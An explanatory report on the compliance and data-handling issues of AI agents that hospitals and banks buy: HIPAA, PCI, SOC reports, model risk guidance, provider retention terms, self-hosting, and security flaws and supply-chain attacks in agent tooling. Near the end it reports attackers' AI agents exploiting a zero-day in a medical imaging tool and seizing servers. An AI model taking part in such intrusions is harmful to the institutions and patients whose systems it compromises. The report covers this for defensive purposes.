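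The usual remedy is to keep card numbers away from the agent. The agent sends the patient a link to a payment company's page, the patient types the number there, and the hospital group receives a token, a substitute value that a thief could not use elsewhere. A filter can also remove card numbers from incoming mail before the text reaches the model. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, which helps the filter recognise card numbers, but about one in ten unrelated 16-digit numbers will pass the same check by chance, so a strict filter will delete some invoice and claim numbers that the agent needs.

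### When the buyer needs a SOC 1 report

A SOC 1 report addresses whether the vendor's work produces correct accounts, which none of these security rules cover. A buyer needs one when a vendor's mistake could put a wrong figure in the buyer's financial statements and the buyer's own checks might not catch it. For example, a bank needs one if it lets an agent post loan payments or calculate interest, but normally not if the agent only drafts letters.

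The hospital group's payment plans fall somewhere in between. If the agent sets up 1,000 plans a month averaging $1,500 (invented figures), it handles $18 million a year that patients owe. If hospital staff reconcile every plan with the original bill, the hospital's auditors can rely on that check and may not need anything from the vendor. If the plans take effect without staff review, as in the knee case, the auditors will probably ask for a SOC 1 report or do more testing themselves.

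The vendor's SOC 1 report should be a Type 2 report that covers most of the hospital's financial year. The buyer should also read the control objectives, because the vendor writes them. An objective that payment plans be complete and accurate is much more useful here than one about office access.

Auditors often test an automated calculation, such as dividing the balance by twelve, only once or a few times, because the same code will keep giving the same answer until someone changes it. So few tests aren't enough if a language model chooses the amount, because the model can give different answers to similar cases and the provider may update it. A vendor can avoid much of this problem by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code.

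### Model risk management

Banks have a separate tradition of checking whether a model is fit for its use. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Model risk is the chance of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Security controls don't remove this risk, because a credit model on encrypted servers with perfect access controls might still underestimate how many borrowers will default.

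On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the basic method of validation, in which a model is examined, usually before its first use, by people independent enough to object to it. They check whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. A bank that buys a model should do the same, even if the vendor withholds the code or training data.

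The new guidance is weaker and narrower than the old. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists changes including a narrower definition of "model", a threshold of $30 billion in assets and a statement that departing from the guidance won't by itself bring criticism from regulators. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models, and regulators can still act if poor handling of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

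The regulators' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators explain in a footnote that these are "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to sort out many of the concerns about agents themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage exaggerates the problem because there were very few such lawsuits in 2021, but the complaint about missing guidance was fair when the article appeared.

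It is less clear how much the banks lost through the exclusion. The 2011 guidance defined a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits credit scoring much better than email drafting, so banks that applied it to language models were stretching it. The exclusion also leaves an odd boundary within a single product. If a large bank's agent calls a credit-scoring model and then offers the customer a loan, the guidance covers the score but not the agent's decisions to request it and offer the loan.

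The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new name for artificial intelligence in general, following an executive order, and doesn't mean a system that surpasses people. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. The OCC advises rating an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start a transaction may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By that reasoning, the hospital group's payment plans need tighter control than its letters to doctors, which a clerk checks before sending.

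According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC says some existing principles of model risk management may be a useful guide for AI agents. But a bank may need to change how often it tests an agent and who does the testing, because the agent's answers vary and an outside provider may keep updating the model. The OCC also suggests that banks consider the new data an agent creates, such as prompts and logs, and treat its permissions as something an attacker could exploit. The framework is advice to examiners and creates no new requirements for banks, but a bank can expect its examiner to ask about these points and will probably pass the questions on to its vendor.

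According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the state regulators' umbrella group has also published guidance for inspecting AI, with questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so their guidance may reach more small banks than the OCC's.

In April, the OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the federal regulators also planned to ask the public about banks' use of generative AI and agents "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request through 2 December, although the regulators could have published one elsewhere. For now, banks are not required to validate an agent as carefully as a credit model.

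### One payment plan under several rules

These rules overlap with HIPAA in the knee patient's payment plan. Suppose the patient owes $2,400 and the agent spreads it over twelve payments of $200.

| What happens | Does HIPAA apply? | Which financial rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works out the plan from the bill and the insurer's email | Yes | No financial security rule, in most cases |
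| The patient gives the hospital a card number for the monthly payments | Yes | PCI DSS |
| A bank processes each card payment | No, the bank is exempt | PCI DSS and the bank's own privacy and security rules |
| The bank also manages the hospital's unpaid accounts | Yes, the bank is a business associate for that work | The bank's own privacy and security rules |
| A finance company lends the patient the money | Not to the lender's own loan records | FTC Safeguards Rule |
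| A collection agency pursues missed payments for the hospital | Yes, the agency is a business associate | FTC Safeguards Rule |

Billing data count as PHI even without a diagnosis. A name next to a balance owed to a hospital is information about payment for care, so a spreadsheet of payment plans needs the same protection as a referral letter. A patient's card number is also PHI while the hospital group or its agent vendor holds it with their account. PCI DSS then applies in addition to HIPAA.

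The bank's exemption comes from the HIPAA statute, which excludes financial institutions when they authorise, process, clear or settle payments, or do similar work. HHS reads the exemption as covering the movement of money rather than every service a bank sells. If the hospital group pays the bank to track which patients are behind on payments and send them reminders, the bank is doing the hospital's billing work and needs a BAA. The agent vendor can't use the exemption for its payment plans, because it is neither a bank nor working for one.

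Offering instalments doesn't usually make the hospital group itself a financial institution under the Safeguards Rule. The FTC gives the example of a shop that isn't covered if it only accepts other companies' cards and occasionally lets customers defer payment. A hospital differs from a shop, and a group that set up 1,000 plans a month would struggle to argue that it did so only occasionally, so it should get legal advice before relying on the comparison. The case for coverage would be stronger if the group charged interest or issued its own credit card.

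Under the federal Truth in Lending rules, a business that regularly lets consumers pay in more than four instalments under written agreements can count as a creditor, even if it charges no interest. It must then disclose the terms before the consumer is committed. The agent's twelve-month plan takes effect immediately, so it could put the hospital group in breach of these rules even if every system holding the patient's data remained secure.

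## Where does the data go when an agent calls a model?

After the agent has finished with the knee patient's referral letter, there may be a dozen copies of it. The agent vendor holds some, the model provider holds others, and smaller suppliers hold the rest. Vendors mostly advertise what happens to the model provider's copies, which are often the first to be deleted.

### One letter, copy by copy

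The letter reaches the hospital group by email, and the original stays in the mailbox. The vendor's software saves a copy in its own database so it can resume the case if a step fails. If the agent can search old letters, the software also splits the text into passages and stores them in a search index, along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A model computes those numbers, so the letter may go to a model provider before the agent starts work.

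The agent then makes its five model calls, and the software sends the letter with each one. If the vendor logs full prompts, its traces contain five copies of the letter. A monitoring company may hold the same traces.

The model doesn't store the letter. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as "stateless", meaning that they store no prompts or answers. The systems around a model do store data, including calculations from recent prompts, which providers cache to avoid repeating the work when an agent resends the same text. Under the terms of 6 November 2026, OpenAI may keep this cached data in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* (as of 30 October 2026), Google's Gemini models cache by default with the same limit, and some of them write the cached data to disk when memory runs out.

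Some features also store whole conversations for later use. OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to build agents, keeps them for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI's Agents API keeps them until the vendor deletes them.

Providers keep a separate log to catch customers who use models for fraud, hacking and other abuse. OpenAI's log holds prompts and answers for up to 30 days. At 50,000 calls a month, it would contain about 50,000 of the hospital group's prompts at any time. A provider's software is unlikely to flag a letter about a knee but might flag one about an overdose. If it flags a prompt, a person may read it and the provider may keep it for much longer. Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (as of 8 June 2026).

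| Where a copy may remain | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Case database | Agent vendor | Until the vendor deletes it |
| Search index | Agent vendor or an index company | The same, if the vendor remembers to delete it there too |
| Prompt logs and traces | Agent vendor and monitoring company | Whatever the vendor has set |
| Cache | Model provider | Up to 24 hours at OpenAI and Google |
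| Stored conversations | Model provider | At OpenAI, from 30 days to indefinitely |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Model provider or cloud platform | Often 30 days |
| Human review queue | Model provider or cloud platform | Up to two years at Anthropic |
| Connected tools | Email, billing and search companies | Their own rules |
| Backups | Any of the above | Often weeks after the original has gone |

Suppose the vendor deletes cases after 90 days and keeps each backup for 35 days (invented figures). The letter then remains in storage for 125 days, even if the model provider stores nothing.

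### What the big providers promise

The five big suppliers make business customers nearly the same promise about training on their data. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, of 1 September 2026, rules out training on enterprise data without explicit permission. Google Cloud (30 October 2026) and Microsoft (1 May 2026) also require the customer's permission. Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models from several makers, ruled out using prompts to train Amazon's own models.

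In all these terms, the customer is the account holder, which here is the agent vendor. The vendor could therefore give the permission without the hospital group seeing the request.

Retention differs much more. Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which they don't store prompts or answers after responding, with stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have to approve a customer first. On Bedrock, the customer sets a retention mode, and the service blocks requests to any model that needs more retention than the mode allows, according to AWS's *Data retention* (23 November 2026). That is a good safeguard, but the setting applies to one region at a time, so a vendor that sets it in Virginia and later adds servers in Oregon has to set it again.

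Signing up for an API doesn't automatically include a business associate agreement (BAA). To use patient data with Anthropic's API, a vendor must sign the BAA and then ask Anthropic to turn on a special configuration. OpenAI offers a BAA too. By 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered BAAs covering only the cloud services they listed as eligible.

| Service, and date of its terms | Default retention | Zero retention | BAA |
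|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API (6 November 2026) | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; longer for some features | With approval | Available; excludes live web search |
| Anthropic API (June to November 2026) | Up to 30 days; two years if flagged | With approval; restricted for the newest models | Available; excludes batch jobs, file storage, code execution and fetching web pages |
| Google's agent platform (October and November 2026) | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts, for customers on the standard online terms | By changing several settings | For eligible services (2025) |
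| Models hosted by Microsoft in its Foundry service (1 May 2026) | A sample of flagged prompts, with no period stated | With approval, for abuse monitoring | For eligible services (2025) |
| Amazon Bedrock (23 November 2026) | Depends on the model | By a setting, if the model allows it | For eligible services (2025) |

Microsoft's terms don't give a retention period, but a Microsoft moderator, Singh (2025), put it at up to 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Once Microsoft has approved a customer and turned off storage for abuse monitoring, the customer's account shows a value called "ContentLogging" as false. The hospital group could ask the vendor for a screenshot of this value to check that storage is off.

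A BAA doesn't guarantee zero data retention (ZDR). Under Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* (24 October 2026), the company keeps prompts from an API account with the HIPAA configuration for the standard period, and that account can't have ZDR. A vendor can instead use an ordinary API account with ZDR, which the BAA also covers, but it normally loses access to the newest models. HIPAA permits either arrangement, since a business associate may store PHI if it protects the data.

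### How a new model changed the terms

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days' data retention wherever customers used it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires storing them. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

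The rule changed who received customers' data on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to share prompts with Anthropic, where people might review them, whereas data for all earlier models had stayed inside Amazon's systems. By 23 November, AWS had stopped the sharing. It now keeps Fable prompts for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. An agent vendor that moved to Fable in June would have changed who held the hospital group's letters without adding a company to its supplier list.

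It is less clear whether Anthropic receives data when its models are used through Google's platform. Anthropic wrote in July that retained data stays with Google, but as of 23 November Google Cloud still told customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. One of these statements is probably out of date. A vendor that uses Fable through Google should get written confirmation of where the data goes.

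Many customers objected to the retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that hospitals and banks could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules. This is overstated for US hospitals, because Anthropic's BAA covers Fable with retention. But a vendor that had promised its own customers zero retention could not use the model without breaking that promise.

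Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated systems scan it. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the content. The service entered public beta in late November, though not yet on Microsoft Foundry, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

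These systems stop provider staff from reading patients' letters, but they also create a new archive. The agent vendor is the "customer" whose cloud account now holds the letters that the provider no longer keeps. The vendor needs to include that archive in its risk analysis and delete it on schedule.

### Exceptions to zero retention

Even with ZDR, a provider may keep some content for safety reasons. Anthropic (2 November 2026) reserves the right to store prompts to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its software flags for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. The software could plausibly flag a hospital's medical photographs of children by mistake.

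OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for a particular model after giving written notice. Depending on the reason for the withdrawal, it then either stores the content in encrypted logs that people can't review unless the law requires it, or stores only the content its classifiers flag, which staff can read. A vendor's statement that it "has ZDR" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and gives a date.

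Features that depend on stored data are a more ordinary exception to ZDR, since an agent can't search a file the provider has deleted. OpenAI's file storage, search indexes, batch jobs and Agents API are all ineligible for ZDR and may store data even when the account has it switched on. The Responses API is eligible, so the hospital group should ask which interface the agent uses as well as whether the vendor has ZDR.

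Customers on Google's platform have to find several of the exceptions themselves. When a model bases an answer on Google Search, Google Cloud stores the search queries for up to three days. It stores prompts that use Google Maps for 30 days. Customers can't turn off this storage while using either feature. If an agent uses Google Maps to look up directions to the surgical clinic, the patient's address could stay in a log for those 30 days.

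Google Cloud also logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days for models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and several GPT models. The *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies regardless of the customer's earlier choices. One person with the right permission accepts it once per project, so an engineer who wants to try a new model could undo a setting the compliance team chose. Some model makers exempt approved projects.

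ZDR can also be temporary. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have ZDR on Fable models only through 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, although it plans to let them hold the data in their own storage.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper wanted to search them for copies of its articles.

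The preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge formally ended the order on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already saved. In November 2025, the court also ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

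If the agent vendor had sent the knee patient's letter through OpenAI's standard API on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted it from its logs by 1 July. Under the order, OpenAI would have had to keep the model's answer, which might repeat the patient's name and diagnosis, until at least the autumn. A BAA alone would not have prevented this, because BAAs allow whatever the law requires. ZDR would have prevented it, because OpenAI would have had no log to preserve. A court could make a similar order against the agent vendor, which would then have to preserve its own database and traces.

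### Finding the gap in a subprocessor list

A subprocessor is a supplier that handles customers' data on a vendor's behalf. Many vendors publish a list of their subprocessors because European privacy law gives customers a say in the choice. Any subprocessor that handles PHI needs its own BAA, but the lists rarely show which subprocessors have signed one.

Suppose the agent vendor has signed a BAA with the hospital group and publishes the list below. The hospital group added the last two columns, based on the path of the letter and the vendor's written answers.

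| Supplier | Purpose on the list | What it receives in the knee case | BAA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Hosting | Everything the vendor stores | Yes |
| Model provider | AI features | Five prompts containing the letter | Yes, for one account |
| Monitoring company | Error tracking | Traces containing the letter | No |
| Web search company | Optional enrichment | Search terms, perhaps with patient details | No |

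The monitoring company breaks the chain in every case the agent handles, even though "error tracking" sounds harmless. The web search company breaks it only if someone turns the feature on. The list may also be missing a supplier, because the agent searches old letters but no company on the list runs a search index. Either the vendor runs the index itself, which is fine, or the list is out of date. The hospital group can find such gaps by matching each place where a copy may remain to the company on the list that holds it.

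Anthropic's BAA (7 November 2026) covers only the single organisation account that accepted it. If an engineer at the vendor pastes a real letter into a separate test account to investigate a fault, the BAA doesn't apply. Anthropic also lets customers with a BAA use connectors to outside systems, but the BAA doesn't cover the data they send there, so a feature's availability in a "HIPAA-ready" account doesn't mean it is suitable for patient records.

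OpenAI's BAA excludes web search with live internet access but allows an offline mode for accounts with ZDR. The preview version of web search ignores the offline setting and searches the live internet. A vendor using the preview version could turn on offline mode, see no error and still send search terms outside the BAA.

If the list names "Microsoft Azure", which company handles the prompts depends on the model. Microsoft handles them for models it hosts itself, and it doesn't pass them to OpenAI. For Claude models in Foundry, an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum names Anthropic as the data processor, with Microsoft handling identity and billing, so Microsoft's BAA may not cover the prompts. Anthropic's own pages conflict on whether its BAA does. Its coverage list includes Claude in Foundry, but its October page excludes anything bought through another company's cloud. The hospital group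 shouldn't let the vendor send any letters through Claude in Foundry until one of the two companies has confirmed in writing that its BAA applies.

### Not trained on, not retained, not seen by staff

Sales pages often use a phrase such as "your data stays private" without distinguishing between three possible promises: not to train on the data, not to keep it, and not to let the provider's staff read it. OpenAI's description of zero data retention (ZDR) is clearer because it addresses each one separately.

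A provider can make any one of these promises without making the others. Under its standard API terms, OpenAI doesn't train models on the letter but keeps it in a log for up to 30 days. With Claude Fable on Bedrock, Amazon keeps the letter and its staff may read it, although Anthropic never receives it. Google Cloud describes one set of logs as "ZDR-aligned" (ZDR stands for zero data retention), even though they last up to 30 days. It uses the label because the logs stay in the customer's environment and, for customers with a negotiated master agreement, no one at Google reviews them. Those are limits on access, but a buyer would reasonably expect "ZDR" to mean that the data isn't stored.

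A SOC 2 audit or a HIPAA assessment of the agent vendor would normally test them to quite different degrees.

| Promise | SOC 2 Type 2 audit | HIPAA assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen by staff | Usually tested, through controls on who has access | Usually reviewed, through access rules and logs |
| Not retained | Tested if the vendor has promised a deletion period, most often under the confidentiality category | Covers secure disposal, but HIPAA sets no maximum period for keeping PHI |
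| Not trained on | Rarely tested, unless the vendor has made it a commitment with a control behind it | Compares permitted uses in the BAA with the vendor's policies, but seldom inspects training data |

Both would mainly cover the vendor's own staff and systems. The vendor's SOC 2 audit usually excludes the model provider, so the auditor may confirm that the vendor has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement without checking whether the provider deletes anything. The provider's own SOC 2 report may include a test of deletion. Training is the hardest of the three to verify from outside, because a model trained on the letter might never repeat any of it.

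## What does self-hosting change, and what does it leave to the buyer?

Self-hosting moves many copies of the knee patient's letter onto systems that the hospital group controls. The hospital can then keep or delete the case database, the search index and the traces. The model provider may still receive the letter, because an agent running on the hospital's systems can call a model hosted elsewhere. Vendors use "self-hosted" whether or not the model provider receives the letter.

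### What vendors sell under the name

In the most common arrangement, the vendor supplies its software as a package and the hospital group runs it in its own cloud account. The group can also run the package in its own data centre or on a network with no outside connection.

| Arrangement | Where the letters are | Who holds the encryption keys | What leaves the buyer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
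| Buyer's cloud account | On the cloud host's machines, in the buyer's account | The buyer, usually through the host's key service | Usage data, licence checks and error reports |
| Buyer's data centre | On the buyer's machines | The buyer | The same, unless the buyer blocks them |
| Isolated network | On the buyer's machines | The buyer | Nothing automatically, though staff may carry logs out for support |
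| Split design | Records with the buyer, settings and run history with the vendor | Each for what it stores | Run status, and sometimes pieces of prompts |
| Self-hosted agent that calls an outside model | With the buyer and the model provider | Each for its own copies | Every prompt |

A buyer who wants to keep records in-house should first ask whether the agent calls an outside model. If the hospital group runs the agent on its own servers but the agent calls a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, 50,000 prompts a month still go to the provider, where its retention terms apply. The hospital group does benefit from using its own account with the provider, because it then signs the BAA, asks for zero data retention and sees any request for permission to train on its data. Otherwise, the agent vendor would handle these.

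In a split design, the vendor hosts the control system, which stores settings, schedules runs and sends updates. The software that handles patient records runs at the hospital. Vendors like this design because they can fix problems without visiting each customer. But if the agent labels each run with the patient's name, the vendor's control system holds PHI. And because the control system can send commands into the hospital, someone who breaks into the vendor might reach the records even though the vendor stores none of them.

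The smaller flows are easy to miss. A licence check may send only a customer number, but the agent may stop working if it can't reach the vendor's server. Telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker, often contains only counts of runs and errors. Error reports carry more risk, because they can include whatever data the software was processing when it failed. A self-hosted agent that sends error reports to Sentry's cloud could include the referral letter in them under the default settings. The hospital group can find these flows by blocking all outgoing connections from a test installation and seeing which ones the agent attempts.

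Self-hosting also moves the access tokens for email, patient records and billing onto the hospital's server. In the Drift breach, attackers took hundreds of customers' tokens from one supplier. Self-hosting keeps the hospital's tokens out of a theft like that, but they are still stored together, so an attacker who got into the hospital's agent server would find all of them.

### When HIPAA applies to the vendor

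Self-hosting can take the agent vendor outside HIPAA. According to HHS, a company that sells or provides software to a covered entity is not a business associate if it has no access to PHI. It is a business associate if it needs that access to provide its service, and HHS gives the examples of a company that hosts patient information on its own server and one that sees patient information while troubleshooting.

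A vendor of self-hosted software is most likely to become a business associate under HIPAA while troubleshooting. Suppose the agent starts putting payment plans on the wrong accounts and the hospital's IT staff can't work out why. The vendor's engineer joins a video call, and a hospital employee opens a trace on the shared screen, showing a patient's name, diagnosis and balance. Whether one accidental glimpse makes the vendor a business associate might be arguable, but a vendor that routinely fixes faults this way needs PHI to do its job, so it has to sign a BAA before the call.

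| What the vendor does | Is it a business associate? |
|---|---|
| Delivers software and updates, and sees no PHI | No |
| Investigates faults using invented patients | No |
| Regularly receives error reports that contain prompts | Very probably |
| Looks at real cases to fix faults | Yes |
| Stores run labels with patients' names in its control system | Yes |
| Stations an employee mainly at the hospital | The hospital may treat that person as part of its own workforce |

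A vendor that falls outside HIPAA has no HIPAA duty to analyse risks or report breaches, and HHS can't penalise it for weak safeguards. If it discovers a serious flaw in its software, only the contract or some other law obliges it to tell the hospital group quickly. The hospital group can still ask for a BAA, so that one is in place before the first support call.

The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the hospital group runs such a model on its own machines, the model's maker receives no PHI and needs no BAA. The group can drop the model provider from its supplier chain and doesn't have to follow that provider's retention terms.

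A cloud host that can't decrypt the records is still a business associate under HIPAA, but HHS lets it divide some of the Security Rule's work with the customer. If only the hospital group controls who can view the data, the group might handle logins while the host handles encryption. The host must still protect the administrative tools that run its servers. HHS tells both sides to confirm the division in writing, in the BAA or elsewhere.

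That document could matter a great deal after a breach, because HHS does not hold the host responsible for failures that are entirely the customer's. If the hospital group agreed to control the logins and left the agent's database open, investigators would take that into account. The host also doesn't have to notify the hospital under the breach rule if thieves copy properly encrypted data without the key. But HHS points out that encryption doesn't stop malware from corrupting the records or keep them available in an emergency.

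### What the vendor's SOC 2 report still covers

The agent vendor's SOC 2 report covers a system that the vendor runs, not the hospital group's own installation. The auditor may have found that the vendor removes former employees' access promptly and tests its backups. Neither finding is evidence that the hospital's IT department does the same for a database it set up last month.

The tests of how the vendor reviews code, checks outside components and releases updates remain useful, because the hospital group installs the resulting software. The tests of how the vendor controls its support staff also remain useful. The hospital group should check that the system description includes the self-hosted edition, since the vendor may build and release it separately from the hosted one. The hospital group takes over most of the other controls.

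| Duty | What the hospital group has to do |
|---|---|
| Patching | Hear about each security fix, test it and install it, sometimes within a day |
| Access | Grant and remove logins to the agent's server, and replace its tokens |
| Logging | Store the traces, protect them as PHI and delete them on schedule |
| Backups | Make them, and practise restoring the agent from one |
| Monitoring | Notice a strange login or a stalled queue at three in the morning |
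| Incident response | Work out what an intruder reached, and preserve the evidence |

Some vendors will do part of this work for a fee. If the work requires the vendor to log in to a server that holds patients' referral letters, the vendor becomes a business associate again.

LiteLLM (2026) describes a bug, recorded on 18 March, in its software for connecting applications to language models. The bug could write customers' access keys in plain text into logs and traces, where anyone with access could read them. LiteLLM could correct the code, but each self-hosting customer had to clean its own logs and replace its own keys.

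In another failure, a large customer's self-run servers repeatedly ran out of memory between 7 and 9 September, and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM had written a fix on 3 September but left it out of the stable version it released two days later. It rated the incident as medium because only one customer had the outage. If a hospital used an agent to answer referral letters and handled 10,000 cases a month, a two-day outage could leave a backlog of about 670 cases.

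### Flaws in the tools

Several popular tools for building and running agents had critical flaws in 2025 and 2026. Researchers usually rate the severity of flaws on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10.

n8n, a workflow tool that connects applications and that many companies run on their own servers, had a flaw with the maximum score. An outsider with no account could read files on the server and sometimes take it over. n8n published a fixed version on 18 November 2025 and the public warning on 7 January 2026, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). The security company Cyera, which found the flaw, estimated that 100,000 servers were potentially exposed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* reports. After the warning, scans by the Shadowserver Foundation still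 found almost 60,000 vulnerable servers on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*.

Those counts probably overstate the danger. The n8n flaw could be exploited only under particular conditions, and the security firm Horizon3.ai found that none of its customers met them, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in automation tool*. Still, tens of thousands of organisations and individuals running their own n8n servers had not installed a free fix for a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

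The warning came 50 days after the fix, so a hospital that installed every new version within a month would have been safe well before it. Waiting for the news would have meant starting to patch when attackers also had the details. On 13 January, Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) published *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026), telling users to update immediately. On 6 February, it issued another alert under the same title about a different critical flaw, so anyone who had installed the January fix had to update again.

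Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, has a worse record. Arghire (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, that attackers were using a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a Langflow server. In late October, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed two more flaws rated 9.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the flaws affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only fix was to upgrade to version 1.13.0.

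Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on 22 October. A cautious administrator who chose the smaller update would still have had both flaws. The Hacker News found that version 1.12.8 automatically logged everyone in as an administrator by default, although a note in the code warned that the setting "should only be used in development environments". Version 1.13 turns the setting off. It is unclear whether turning it off in an earlier version protected a server from the two flaws. At the end of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws included six earlier Langflow flaws, but neither of these two.

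Installing patches promptly would not have protected users of MONAI Label, an open-source AI tool for medical images. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), an attacker's AI agents found an unreported flaw in the tool in September 2026 and used it within about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the server. The campaign targeted universities in East Asia. CISA added the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.8, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, about 11 weeks after the attacks began. A hospital could have protected an unpatched copy only by keeping outsiders from reaching it, for instance by allowing connections only from its own radiology department.

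Some owners expose their servers to the internet without any flaw in the software. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, doesn't ask for a password and by default accepts connections only from the same computer. An owner who changes that default so that colleagues can connect may let in the whole internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries that were reachable from the internet. They had scanned for most of a year, so the servers weren't all open at once, and many were on home connections. Probably few of them held patient data, but a hospital department that set up its own model server could easily make the same mistake.

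These figures don't show that self-hosted agents are less secure than hosted ones. Makers of downloadable software have to disclose flaws so that customers will update, while a hosted service can often fix a flaw without telling the public. But a hosted vendor fixes its system once for all its customers, whereas each self-hosting customer has to install the update, and the n8n scans suggest that many don't.

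### Malicious updates

Updating quickly can also be dangerous, as LiteLLM's users learned twice in 2026. On 24 March, attackers put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python components. The versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code.

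Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, but according to an NHS Digital alert, PyPI quarantined them almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also advised that anyone who installed the component during a window of more than five hours might be affected. A hospital checking its records should use the longest window.

*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations may have had credentials exposed. The recruiting start-up Mercor told Fortune (2026) it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Many of the affected organisations may never have chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

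The March incident did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's hosted cloud or ran its official packaged image, which used fixed versions of each component instead of fetching the newest. But on 21 October, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published another malicious version, both on PyPI and as a packaged image. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. LiteLLM says the private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

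The October incident began with a mundane mistake in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key. It removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated systems download the same component repeatedly, so this isn't a count of victims. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but the attackers were trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. LiteLLM advised affected users to replace every password and key that the computer could reach. For the hospital group's agent server, that would mean the ones for email, patient records and billing.

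A good SOC 2 audit of LiteLLM's release process might or might not have caught the uncancelled key. A self-hosting buyer should still check whether a vendor's report covers controls for cancelling keys.

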